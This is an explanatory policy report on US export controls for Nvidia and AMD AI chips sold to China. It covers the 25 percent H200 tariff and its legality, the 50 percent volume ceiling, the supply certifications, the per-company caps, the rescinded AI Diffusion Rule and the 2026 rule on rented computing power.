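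Trump also exempted chips for use in US data centers, repairs, research and development, startups, consumer products, industry and the public sector. The Commerce Secretary can add other uses that strengthen the US technology supply chain. These exemptions cover nearly every reason to import an H200 and keep it in the country. But a "U.S. data center" means a facility needing more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, so a large, established company that put H200s in a 20-megawatt facility might owe the tariff unless another exemption applied.

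Importers who re-export goods can usually reclaim nearly all the duty they paid, a refund known as drawback. Trump ruled that out for this tariff, as he did for his steel and aluminum tariffs.

### The earlier 15 percent arrangement

The tariff replaced a cruder arrangement from August 2025, when Trump said he would license sales of the H20 if Nvidia gave the government 15 percent of the revenue. Several former officials doubted that this was legal, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025), and a BIS official said the licenses did not list the payment as a condition. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the administration what legal authority it had for the arrangement.

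Nvidia's H20 sales under the 2025 licenses came to about $60 million, according to *英伟达披露过去一个季度向中国出售少量H200晶片* (2026), a report in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that cites Bloomberg. The government's 15 percent share under the arrangement would have been only about $9 million, and it is unclear whether the government ever collected it.

For the H200, the government had a written proclamation and a customs agency to collect the money, but the new method has its own legal weakness. The government could argue that the constitutional ban on export taxes did not apply to the H20s because they went to China from Taiwan. That argument does not cover the H200s, which leave from the United States.

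### Whether the tariff is legal

The Constitution's Export Clause forbids the federal government to tax goods exported from any state, and Congress cannot waive it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), the Supreme Court has applied the clause to more than taxes on the goods themselves. The Court struck down a tax on bills of lading (the shipping documents that accompany exports) and taxes on insurance for export voyages. But it upheld an income tax on a company whose main business was exporting, because the tax did not single out exports.

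The government's best argument that the tariff is not an export tax is that it collects the money when chips enter the country. A company that made H200s in the United States and sold them to China would owe no tariff, and some imported chips that stay in the country might be subject to it. But if two identical H200s arrive on the same plane, one for a large data center in Texas and the other for Shenzhen, the tariff is zero on the first and $6,750 on the second because of where each is going next. The second chip is on the plane only because BIS requires it to pass through the United States. This looks very much like a tax on exports.

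The government may charge exporters a fee that covers the cost of a service, but the 25 percent tariff would be hard to defend as such a fee. It is a percentage of the chip's value, and inspecting a $27,000 chip does not cost more than inspecting a $10,000 one. The exporter also pays the laboratory separately.

The tariff may also violate the Export Control Reform Act, which bans any fee charged "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. No court appears to have interpreted these words. The government can point out that a company owes the tariff only when it imports chips, so one that gets a license and never uses it pays nothing. But Vivian Dong, a lawyer at the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, argues in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (2026) that the tariff is the price of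 getting a license and that the government has only changed where it collects the money. Trump described the H20 payment in similar terms, saying he wanted Nvidia's chief executive to "pay us as a country something".

The tariff also needs a basis in Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. The Supreme Court has accepted since 1976 that this can include charging money. When the Court struck down Trump's tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act in February 2026, it noted that Section 232 authorizes duties.

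This tariff has little to do with the threat Trump named. He cited the Commerce Secretary's finding that the United States fully manufactures only about 10 percent of the chips it needs and depends on foreign suppliers for the rest. Chips on their way to China do not add to that dependence, and Trump exempted most of the imports that do. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the government might be "adjusting imports to impose tariffs" rather than imposing tariffs to adjust imports. Defenders could reply that the tariff encourages Nvidia to make its export chips in the United States, and that courts have often deferred to presidents on trade. The Secretary's full report might help settle the matter, but the Commerce Department had not published it when the Congressional Research Service wrote in March.

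### Whether the testing is an excuse for the tariff

Many observers think the government requires testing in the United States mainly so that it can collect the 25 percent. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint in January 2026 said that the security review and the unusual route were needed so that the government could charge its share like a tariff. *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026), by the law firm White & Case, notes that importing the chips for testing triggers the tariff and that this fits Trump's earlier demand for a 25 percent share. Trump made that demand on December 8, two weeks before the Commerce Secretary sent him the report on which the tariff is formally based.

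Officials openly linked the tariff to chip exports. When Trump signed the proclamation, he said the government would be "making 25 per cent of the sale", according to Finance News Network's *US Imposes Tariff on Semiconductor Imports*. White House staff secretary Will Scharf said the duty covered chips "transshipped through the United States to other foreign countries".

The details of the rule are better evidence than these remarks. BIS lets the laboratory test a sample but requires the whole shipment to enter the United States. If testing were the only purpose, Nvidia could send a few hundred randomly chosen chips to the United States and ship the thousands of others directly from Taiwan once the sample passed. That would make it easier to swap chips, but BIS could have reduced the risk by requiring seals and serial numbers.

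BIS has also accepted checks done abroad. Under its January 2025 due diligence rule, the presumption that a chip needs a license can be overcome if an approved packaging company confirms the chip's transistor count. Several of the approved companies are Taiwanese.

The binding text requires testing in the "customs territory" of the United States, which excludes foreign trade zones, sites inside the country where companies can hold goods and send them abroad again without paying duty. BIS's export controls apply in the zones as they do elsewhere in the country, so testing there would be just as secure. Excluding them mainly means that the chips have to pass through customs, where the tariff applies. This wording may be the most telling detail, but it may also be loose drafting, since BIS wrote simply "in the United States" when it explained the rule.

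Testing still has a real security rationale. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the conditions would make it clearer what companies were exporting and help keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. An independent check is a sensible precaution because Nvidia has often designed chips to fit just under a limit. Testing in the United States also lets US officials inspect or seize a suspicious shipment without asking Taiwan for help. Customs records give them a count of the chips that does not depend on Nvidia's certifications, which would help them enforce the 50 percent ceiling.

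The testing can be useful even if the government located it in the United States to collect the tariff. Without the tariff, BIS might well have required an independent test anyway, but it is hard to see why it would have sent every chip through the United States. If a court struck down the tariff, the case for testing would remain, and BIS could let laboratories test the chips in Taiwan.

### Who could challenge it in court

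As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have sued to overturn the chip tariff. The year's big tariff cases concern other laws. For example, JURIST's *Multistate coalition files lawsuit in CIT challenging Trump administration global tariffs* (2026) covers a suit by a group of states against tariffs under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. In the closest case the Congressional Research Service found, two Nvidia shareholders sued in Delaware in January. They argued that the government may not demand payment for a license but asked only to see company records.

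Nvidia pays the tariff and would be the obvious plaintiff, but it had a strong reason not to sue, because the government could have responded by refusing the licenses. That reason is weaker now that Nvidia has stopped shipping, though the company still depends on BIS for other sales.

Dong argues that many others could sue, including rival chipmakers, cloud companies that rent computing power to Chinese customers, and American buyers who face longer waits for chips. The theory is that Trump granted the licenses in return for the payments, so anyone the licenses harm can challenge the payments. The weak point is that a court that ruled for them could cancel the tariff and leave the licenses in place. Nvidia could then sell to China on better terms, and its rivals would be worse off.

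States that tax Nvidia's profits may have a better claim. They tax a share of the company's net income, which the tariff reduces, so cancelling the tariff would directly repair their loss. Nvidia's statement that it bears the whole cost supports this argument but weakens any claim by Chinese buyers, who would struggle to show that they had paid more.

### How much money the tariff has raised

The government does not appear to have published how much it has collected from the tariff, but Nvidia's accounts allow a rough estimate. A 25 percent tariff on all $2.4 billion of its licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter that ended on October 25 would be $600 million. In the previous quarter, Hopper sales to China were less than 1 percent of Nvidia's $89 billion in data center revenue, so the tariff on them would have been less than $223 million. The total on sales through October 25 would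 therefore be at most about $820 million.

The actual figure for those sales could be lower. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that the $2.4 billion is not all H200 revenue, and some Hopper products may not owe the tariff. Customs officials may also have accepted values below the sale price.

Chips that entered the United States but remained unsold would raise the total. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cited Reuters as reporting that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval. If they had all come through the United States at $27,000 each, the tariff would have been about $4 billion. The article does not give their route, and a stockpile that large is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales.

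Early expectations were much higher. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* cites an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimate of $6.5 billion, which would be only 0.13 percent of US tax revenue. Raising that much would take $26 billion in sales, or about 960,000 chips at $27,000 each. Even the full $600 million for the October quarter would be less than 1 percent of Nvidia's $65.3 billion profit for the same period, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. The money goes to the Treasury, so none of it automatically pays for the engineers and inspectors BIS lacks.

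## The 50 percent ceiling on sales to China

The January 2026 rule uses the 50 percent ceiling to limit how many chips Chinese companies can buy. The laboratory test and the tariff do not limit the number.

### How BIS counts

In its explanation of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) based the ceiling on the number of chips shipped to China and Macau relative to the number shipped to US customers. The binding text, in paragraph (dd)(1)(iii), uses the chips' combined total processing performance (TPP) instead.

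For a single product the two counts agree, because every chip has the same TPP. For the H200 the test is:

15,832 × H200s sent to China ≤ ½ × 15,832 × H200s shipped in the United States

Dividing both sides by 15,832 leaves a count of chips.

Counting chips and counting TPP give different limits when a chip is sold in faster and slower versions under the same name. Nvidia sells the H200 as a module for large servers, with a TPP of 15,832, and as a slower plug-in card, with a TPP of about 13,400. If US customers had bought 100,000 cards, a cap based on the number of chips would allow 50,000 of the faster modules to go to China, while a cap based on TPP would allow about 42,000.

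The card and module versions of the H200 arguably have separate ceilings, because BIS identifies a product by five figures that the applicant declares, including TPP and memory capacity. Lawyers at Covington share this reading, and Flanagan and colleagues write that the comparison is with US shipments of the "identical" chips. By the same logic, the older H100 would also have its own ceiling, since it has the same TPP as the H200 but slower memory.

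The US side of the comparison covers sales from the date the chip first went on sale to American customers until the exporter applies for the license. The total is cumulative, so a chip that an American company bought in 2024 and has since scrapped still counts. BIS counts only chips for use in the United States, which excludes those an American company bought for a data center in Ireland.

Suppose US customers had received 1.78 million H200s when Nvidia applied. Those chips total about 28.2 billion TPP. Dividing half of that by 15,832, the TPP of one H200, gives a ceiling of 890,000 chips. The ceiling could never fall, and each further 100,000 H200s sold in the United States would raise it by 50,000. If US shipments had reached 1.88 million by Nvidia's next application, the ceiling would be 940,000.

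An application for sales above the ceiling loses case-by-case review and goes back to the presumption of denial, under which BIS can still approve it. CNAS therefore describes the rule as a statement of current policy more than a hard constraint.

### Whether several licenses could add up to more

BIS was much less precise about the Chinese side of the comparison. It gave no start date and did not say whether chips under earlier licenses count.

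Two law firms describe the test as if it counted only the chips in a single application. Flanagan and colleagues apply it to chips exported "under the license", and ArentFox Schiff applies it to the chips "to be exported". Under that reading, the ceiling would limit only the size of a single order. An exporter could file ten applications for 100,000 H200s each, which would each be under 6 percent of 1.78 million but 56 percent in total. BIS's own explanation refers to "aggregate shipments of the product to China and Macau", and it is a better guide to the binding text than the firms' summaries.

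Even if BIS adds up all shipments, it must decide how to count licenses that nobody has used yet. BIS licenses usually last four years. Suppose BIS has licensed 890,000 H200s and Chinese customs officials have not let any in. If BIS counts only shipped chips, its tally is zero, and it could license another 890,000. The buyers could later take delivery of all 1.78 million. If BIS counts licensed chips, a license for a company that has lost interest uses up part of the ceiling until the license expires or BIS cancels it. Counting licensed chips is safer and fits the rule's wording better, since the applicant has to show what exports "will be". BIS does not appear to have announced which method it uses.

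A similar problem could arise with several exporters. Both chipmakers and server companies can apply, and the binding text does not limit the US total to the applicant's own sales. Two exporters could each use the same 1.78 million H200s as the US total unless BIS adds their exports together.

Licensing data that a House committee published in November 2026 raise the question of how strictly BIS has applied the ceiling to AMD. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* reports that BIS approved about 75,000 AMD chips each for subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent and for the ride-hailing company DiDi, and that the data listed all of them as not shipped. If these were MI325Xs, the ceiling would require AMD to have shipped 150,000 in the United States for any one of the licenses and 450,000 for all three. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China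 Mean Fewer* (2026) cites an estimate that fewer than 122,000 had been sold worldwide since the start of 2025.

There may be an innocent explanation. Eastland and Ford note in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that the data do not identify the chip models. AMD also makes the MI308, a weaker chip designed for China, and some or all of the approvals may have been for that chip.

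### Why the estimates range from 800,000 to over two million

Nvidia and AMD do not publish how many of each chip they have sold in the United States, so outsiders have to estimate the numbers. Most start from figures by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI chips. Epoch estimates that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million H100s and H200s worldwide by the end of 2025.

CNAS took 2 million of those to be H200s and assumed that 85 percent went to US customers, based on Epoch's data on where AI supercomputers are. In early 2025 the United States had 74.4 percent of the world's AI computing power and other countries except China had 11.5 percent, so the US share outside China was roughly 85 percent. That gives 1.7 million H200s in the United States and a ceiling of 850,000. Adding AMD's MI325X, converted to H200 equivalents by speed, raises the ceiling to about 890,000, which is half the US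 total of 1.78 million in the example above.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) adopted the CNAS figure and rounded it to 900,000. IAPS's later *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* uses 890,000 but mistakenly ties it to US sales "last year". The figure covers all sales since launch, most of which came before that year.

The Institute for Progress estimated a slightly lower ceiling of about 787,500 H200s and 29,600 MI325Xs. It assumed that 75 percent of the chips went to the United States, without removing China from the comparison. CNAS's method is probably better, because Nvidia could not legally sell H200s to China in those years. Allowing for errors in its data, the institute estimates that the ceiling could be at most about one million.

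McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* counts all 2 million H200s as US sales, which gives a ceiling of 1 million on sales to China.

The much higher figure comes from Saif Khan, who worked on technology and national security at the White House under President Biden. He told Reuters that the rule would allow "about two million advanced AI chips like the H200". Reuters did not report how Khan got this number, but other analysts reach a similar one by including the H100, which also qualifies for case-by-case review and so should have its own ceiling. McGuire estimates that the H100 ceiling could add another million chips. CNAS calculates that if the government licensed every eligible type, including older AMD chips, the total would be equivalent to 2.3 million H200s.

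| Estimate | Chips included | Assumed US share of sales | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress | H200, MI325X | 75% | about 817,000, at most 1 million |
| CNAS | H200, MI325X | 85% | 890,000 |
| McGuire | H200 | 100% | 1 million |
| McGuire | H200, H100 | 100% | 2 million |
| Khan, in Reuters | "like the H200" | not given | about 2 million |
| CNAS | all eligible chips | 85% | 2.3 million |

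The large gap therefore comes from a disagreement about which chips the government will license. CNAS assumed the government would license only the two chips on which it collects the 25 percent tariff. That is a reasonable guess about the administration's motives, but the binding text does not exclude the H100. Nvidia also has little reason to sell H100s to China until it reaches the H200 ceiling, because the H200 is the better chip. The two million figure is best understood as what the rule permits, and 890,000 as what analysts expected the government to allow in practice.

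Analysts also disagree about how fast the ceiling will grow. IAPS expected it to rise by 150,000 chips a quarter at first, which would require 300,000 US sales a quarter. It based this on 2024, when Hopper was Nvidia's main product. According to sales figures cited by the Institute for Progress, worldwide sales of H100s and H200s together peaked at 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024, then fell to 127,000 in the third quarter of 2025 and 23,000 in the fourth. Even if sales continued at that last rate and every chip were an H200 for an American data center, the ceiling would grow by only about 11,500 a quarter, so CNAS and the Institute for Progress were right to expect little growth.

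### A share of one product

The 50 percent ceiling is measured against one product, the H200, rather than total US AI computing power. American customers have mostly stopped buying the H200 because Blackwell is better, and their purchases of newer chips do not raise the ceiling. CNAS notes that US computing power has been roughly tripling every year. If that continues and exports stay fixed, the ceiling will be a third as large relative to the US total after one year, and a ninth as large after two.

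The ceiling is less restrictive in the short run than it sounds. American customers bought their H200s over about two years, but Chinese companies could in principle buy half that number in a few months. They could therefore receive many more H200s in 2026 than American customers bought that year.

BIS said it aimed to keep China's total computing power below that of the United States, but the formula does not measure either country's total. It leaves out chips that Huawei makes, chips smuggled into China and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

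The formula would also be far looser for a newer chip. McGuire calculates that if BIS applied it in 2027 to the GB300, a top Blackwell product, Nvidia could sell 2.5 million of them to China. Americans buy the best chips in the largest numbers, so a fixed share allows the most exports of the chips the United States most wants to keep from China. The limit of 21,000 TPP per chip prevents this, but BIS can raise that limit at any time.

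### The promises about US supply

An exporter under the ceiling must also certify that its sales to China will not leave American customers short. Paragraph (dd)(1)(ii) contains two promises.

The exporter promises not to fill a Chinese order if that would delay any existing or new order from a US customer, allowing for normal delivery times. The promise covers all of the exporter's "advanced-node integrated circuits", which, according to the Institute for Progress, include gaming and smartphone chips as well as AI chips. Under a literal reading, Nvidia could break the promise by sending H200s to China if that made US gamers wait longer for graphics cards. The institute cites reports that Nvidia was expected to cut production of some gaming cards by 30 to 40 percent to use the memory for AI chips.

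The exporter also promises that the exports will not use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or more advanced chips for US users. A foundry is a factory that makes chips designed by other companies, and for AI chips the foundry is nearly always TSMC. The promise covers foundry capacity worldwide, so Nvidia's promise also applies to chips that TSMC would have made for Google, Amazon or Apple.

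Both promises cover only chips for use in the United States. CNAS points out that a company in an allied country has no protection if H200s for China delay its orders.

These promises could limit exports far more than the 50 percent ceiling does if BIS took them seriously. TSMC's chief executive said the company's advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand, and CNAS concluded exporters could not credibly meet the condition. McGuire thinks faithful enforcement would probably block most or all exports, and loose enforcement would not address the concerns behind the controls.

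Exporting H200s that Nvidia had already made may not reduce the supply for American buyers. Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 of them in stock in late 2025, when few American companies were buying them. Selling this stock uses no foundry capacity, and it delays no American orders if no one in the United States has ordered the chips. The Institute for Progress found only weak public evidence that exporting the stock would take chips from Americans.

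The institute raises one complication, which is price. Chinese customers were reportedly paying about $27,000 per chip, while H200s sold online in the United States for $30,000 to $34,000. The institute considers supply diverted if even one US customer would have bought at $27,000 but could not get that price. This stretches the binding text, which is about delayed orders, because a customer who thinks $32,000 is too much has not placed an order that Nvidia could delay. BIS could have copied the fair-pricing provision in the GAIN AI Act, a bill that failed in 2025. Large US buyers may in any case pay less than Chinese buyers, since industry sources told the institute of prices as low as $17,000.

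### How many newer chips an H200 displaces

Making new H200s uses high-bandwidth memory that could go into Nvidia's newer B200s. This memory consists of chips stacked on top of one another and placed beside the processor. An H200 needs six stacks and a B200 needs eight of the same kind, so the 600,000 stacks in 100,000 H200s would be enough for 75,000 B200s.

The Institute for Progress estimates that American customers could lose 75,000 B200s for every 100,000 H200s made for China. The H200s would have a combined TPP of about 1.6 billion and the B200s 2.7 billion, so the United States would lose about 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained.

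The estimate is an upper bound because the institute assumes that the supply of this memory is fixed, so every stack in an H200 is one fewer for other chips. This was nearly true in 2026. SK Hynix, the largest maker, had sold out for the year. Micron expected to meet only half to two thirds of its main customers' demand, and neither company's new factories would reach mass production before 2027. Samsung was expanding, but mainly to make the next generation of memory. Over several years, manufacturers can build more factories, so some of the loss is a delay.

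The estimate also depends on memory being the scarcest input. If the bottleneck were instead TSMC's capacity for making processors, 100,000 H200s would displace about 50,000 B200s, because the B200 has two processor dies, each about the size of the H200's single die. The United States would then lose only about 1.1 times as much computing power as China gained.

The last assumption is that all the displaced chips would have gone to American users. The institute estimates that about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. If the B200s followed the same pattern, about 56,000 of the 75,000 would have gone to Americans, and the ratio would fall from 1.7 to about 1.3. The United States would still lose more computing power than China gained from the H200s, but by a much smaller margin.

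Nvidia's decisions show that H200s compete with its newer chips for manufacturing capacity. It reportedly made about 250,000 H200s in early 2026, then stopped in March while it waited for Beijing to approve imports, and moved the capacity to its new Vera Rubin chips. It resumed H200 production within weeks. At the institute's ratio, the 250,000 H200s could have displaced up to 187,500 B200s, so it would have been hard to defend a certification that they took no capacity from American customers.

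### Whether BIS can enforce the ceiling and the promises

The exporter supplies the numbers and makes more money if BIS accepts them. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told Reuters that the caps might be hard to enforce and called the rule "a Band-Aid". But the ceiling and the supply promises differ greatly in how easily BIS can check them.

Compliance with the ceiling is mostly easy to check. Nvidia knows how many H200s it has shipped, and BIS can compare its figures with invoices and customs records. It is harder to show that the chips were for use in the United States, because Nvidia sells many of them through server makers and has to find out where the finished machines went. If Nvidia sold 2 million H200s worldwide, each additional percentage point of US share would let it sell 10,000 more chips to China. A few large cloud companies probably bought much of the total, so BIS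 could confirm a large part of it by asking them.

The supply promises are much harder to verify. IAPS argues that BIS would find out about a delayed order only if the American customer complained and could connect the delay to an export. Promises about foundry capacity are even harder to check, because TSMC has no reason to volunteer how it divides its production and Nvidia cannot see what TSMC would have made for its other customers. McGuire adds that the Commerce Department would find it difficult, if not impossible, to prove that an exporter had knowingly lied.

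McGuire's point matters for punishing an exporter, but BIS can refuse a license without proving that the exporter lied. The exporter has to provide "necessary supporting data", and BIS can turn down an application because the data are unconvincing. BIS may also check the certifications however it likes, which would include questioning TSMC and the memory makers directly. The Institute for Progress drew up questions for this purpose, such as asking Nvidia how its delivery times had changed over 24 months, or asking TSMC whether other American customers would take the capacity if the Chinese order disappeared. The institute suggests that BIS consider whether missing answers are themselves a reason to refuse.

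BIS appears to cut requests. According to Eastland and Ford, Nvidia and AMD asked to export 3.4 million chips to China and BIS approved nearly 880,000. Alibaba got 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it wanted, though Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD got everything they asked for. The approved total is close to the estimates of the ceiling, but BIS has not explained the cuts and may have applied per-company limits instead.

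Staff shortages at BIS also limit how much it can check. *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff*, a Tom's Hardware report that draws on Bloomberg, put turnover among the agency's rulemaking and licensing employees at nearly 20 percent since 2024. Checking the ceiling would take one competent analyst a few days per chip, while investigating TSMC's order book would take far more work and require TSMC's cooperation.

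The agency's power to refuse licenses also has little effect if its leaders want to approve them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, relays a report by The Information that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler pushed staff to speed up H200 licenses. Two of its anonymous sources said Kessler sometimes told them to approve exports over other departments' objections. The report does not establish that any of the disputed licenses broke the ceiling.

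BIS could make this easier to judge by publishing three numbers for each chip: how many have been delivered to US customers, how many it has licensed for sale to China, and how many have shipped there. Nvidia might object that its sales figures are confidential, but the H200 is an old product, so the figures would reveal little about the company's current business.

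## Ceilings by customer, by country and by rented computing power

The 50 percent ceiling limits the total number of H200s that can go to China, but it would let one company buy all of them. US officials have therefore limited how many each Chinese company may buy. BIS has also designed caps on the computing power that a whole country could import and on the computing power that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad.

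### The limit for each Chinese company

In March 2026, Hawkins and King reported that US officials were considering a limit of 75,000 H200s per Chinese company (*US considers capping Nvidia H200 chips at 75,000 per Chinese customer*). AMD's MI325X would count toward the same limit, so a company could not double its allowance by buying from both chipmakers. The limit was apparently in use by May, when The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* cited a Reuters report that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. In August, James put the allowance at up to 100,000. It is unclear whether officials had raised the limit or the sources disagreed.

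BIS has not published the limit. It is reportedly a term of the individual licenses, so BIS could set a different number for each company without changing any regulation.

Officials wanted to keep any one company from building a very large cluster. A million H200s in one place would make one of the world's largest supercomputers. According to Hawkins and King, 75,000 would fill a mid-size data center of roughly 100 megawatts, a tenth the size of the sites OpenAI is planning. Alibaba and ByteDance had told Nvidia they wanted more than twice that many chips.

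The limit per company does not fix a total, which depends on how many companies BIS approves. For ten companies:

10 × 75,000 = 750,000

10 × 100,000 = 1,000,000

CNAS's estimate of the 50 percent ceiling, 890,000 chips, falls between these figures. With ten buyers, the limit per company barely reduces the total and mainly spreads the chips among buyers. Each new buyer adds 75,000, so a twelfth would bring the total to 900,000. The group of licensed buyers was growing by July, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026).

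The ten companies include Lenovo and Foxconn, which BIS approved as distributors. If chips that Lenovo resells count toward Lenovo's limit rather than the end user's, an internet company could buy 75,000 directly and more through Lenovo. BIS could prevent this by counting chips by end user, but it has not said how it counts them.

The limit is also set as a number of chips rather than an amount of TPP, which favors the faster product. A company that used its whole allowance on MI325Xs would get as much TPP as 99,000 H200s.

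It is unclear whether BIS counts Nvidia and AMD chips together toward a customer's limit. ByteDance and Tencent have licenses for H200s as well as the AMD approvals in the House committee's data. If the AMD chips were MI325Xs and each company could use both licenses in full, its real limit would be at least 150,000 chips. But the AMD chips may have been the weaker MI308, or BIS may plan to enforce the limit when the chips ship.

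A company can also try to get around such a limit by ordering through subsidiaries or friendly companies. PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* (2026) raises the possibility that Chinese authorities would help hide who the buyers are. But every extra buyer needs its own license, which gives BIS a chance to spot the evasion.

### Country allocations in the AI Diffusion Rule

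BIS announced its most ambitious volume caps a week before President Biden left office, in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule was meant to control where companies could build the largest AI clusters. BIS wrote that advanced AI models could make it easier to develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks and conduct mass surveillance. It also thought these models could bring large economic and social benefits if companies it had vetted ran them under secure conditions.

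BIS divided the world into three groups. The United States' closest allies could import chips almost freely, while the presumption of denial remained for China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Every other country got an allocation. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, BIS would presume approval until a country had received 790,000,000 TPP over the three years from 2025 to 2027, and would presume denial after that. In H200s:

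790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 chips

Every country in this group had the same allocation regardless of size, so India would have had no more than Iceland. Digital Policy Alert's *issued interim final rule on export controls* notes that a government could double its allocation by signing an agreement with the United States.

BIS would have counted chips against each country's allocation using the licenses it approved. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set up a public dashboard for the running totals and started the count on January 1, 2025, so orders rushed through before the May compliance date would still count. A country's buyers would still have had a reason to order early, because the allocation might have run out before later orders.

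According to an article in The National Law Review (2026), a customer could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H200s, without a license. This exemption spared universities and ordinary businesses a lot of paperwork, but it could have undermined the country allocations, because BIS counted only licensed chips against them. Thirty customers ordering the maximum for one year would have received 807 million TPP, more than their country's three-year allocation. A large buyer would therefore have had a strong incentive to split its order among many small companies.

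The big cloud companies could also get around the country allocations by passing a security review. A company that passed could get its own allocation, and its chips would no longer count against the host country's. BIS let a company based in the United States or one of 18 close allies keep no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside that group of 19 countries, and no more than 7 percent in any single country outside the group. An American company also had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States.

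An American cloud company with one million H100s, which have the same TPP as H200s, could have put 70,000 of them in India, more than India's entire allocation. With two million, it could have put 140,000 there. The shares would have let companies expand abroad as long as they expanded faster at home, and BIS would not have had to revise them as chips improved. But only the company knows how much computing power it has worldwide, so BIS would have had to rely heavily on the company's own figures.

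None of this took effect. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the AI diffusion rule, saying the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. Morrison Foerster attributes the reversal to protests from industry and from US partners and allies.

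The replacement took 18 months, and the AI Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations until BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026. According to a summary in The National Law Review (2026), the provisions BIS removed included the country groups, the exemption for small orders, the special status for vetted data center companies, and a control on exporting model weights. Because BIS never enforced the allocations, there is no evidence of how well they would have worked.

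### The threshold for rented computing power

Hawkins and King report that most requests for H200 licenses were for use by Chinese companies outside China, including an Alibaba plan for data centers in Malaysia, and that the Trump administration ruled out such use. But BIS had advised in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company could therefore rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia that it could not buy.

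BIS restricted this in an interim final rule, a type of rule that takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. The rule (the "November 2026 rule") has been in force since November 19. Unusually, BIS (2026) said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it.

A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Renting them 757 H200s (11,984,824 TPP) stays under the threshold, but a 758th brings the total to 12,000,656. It takes far fewer of the newer chips to exceed the threshold. According to the National Law Review, 334 B200s, 223 B300s or four racks of Nvidia's GB300 system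 are enough.

The threshold applies to the computing power these customers rent, not the data center's total. A data center with 50,000 H200s needs no license under this provision if it rents only 700 of them to Chinese companies. BIS adds the customers together, so ten Chinese companies renting 100 H200s each would exceed the threshold. A Chinese company cannot avoid the threshold by splitting its order among subsidiaries that rent from the same data center.

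BIS also adds up the computing power provided by "linked data centers", which are networked to share resources and work as one. An operator with three linked sites that each rent 400 H200s to Chinese customers provides about 19 million TPP and needs a license. If the sites were separate, each would provide 6.3 million. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the computing power for Chinese customers apart from the rest.

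A Chinese company could also rent 700 H200s from each of ten unrelated operators without any operator needing a license. The resulting 7,000 chips could easily answer users' questions, but training one large model across ten sites would be much harder. Connecting the sites closely enough to do so might make them count as linked data centers.

TPP measures speed, so the threshold does not depend on how long a customer rents the chips. A customer that rents 750 H200s for a year stays below the threshold, while one that rents 7,500 for five weeks far exceeds it, even though both do about the same amount of computing.

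Exceeding the threshold only means a license is required. BIS reviews applications case by case and could in theory approve any amount, so the threshold is a looser cap than the 50 percent ceiling, above which the presumption of denial applies.

### Who counts the rented chips

The data center operator does the counting, and the chip supplier has to check the count. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that suppliers must obtain the operator's know-your-customer checks, including whether anyone in an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls its customers. If the operator cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows the threshold will be exceeded. The supplier then has to resolve the doubt or get a license.

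Indirect use also counts toward the threshold, such as when a Singaporean company rents the chips to train a model for a company in Beijing. Indirect use is harder to check than ownership, because the data center has to find out what its customer is doing for someone else.

The obligation continues after delivery. An operator that bought its chips for European customers and later rents more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese customers needs a license for the change. Data centers that were already serving Chinese customers on this scale have until February 17, 2027, to get one.

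The rule has two large gaps. It exempts data centers in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. This rule would let a Chinese company rent 10,000 Blackwell chips in Virginia without anyone needing a license. BIS also exempts computing power used only for recommendation systems, such as those that choose what online shoppers see, if the supplier reports the arrangement. The same chips could also train language models, so BIS would have to know what the customer is running to enforce this limit.

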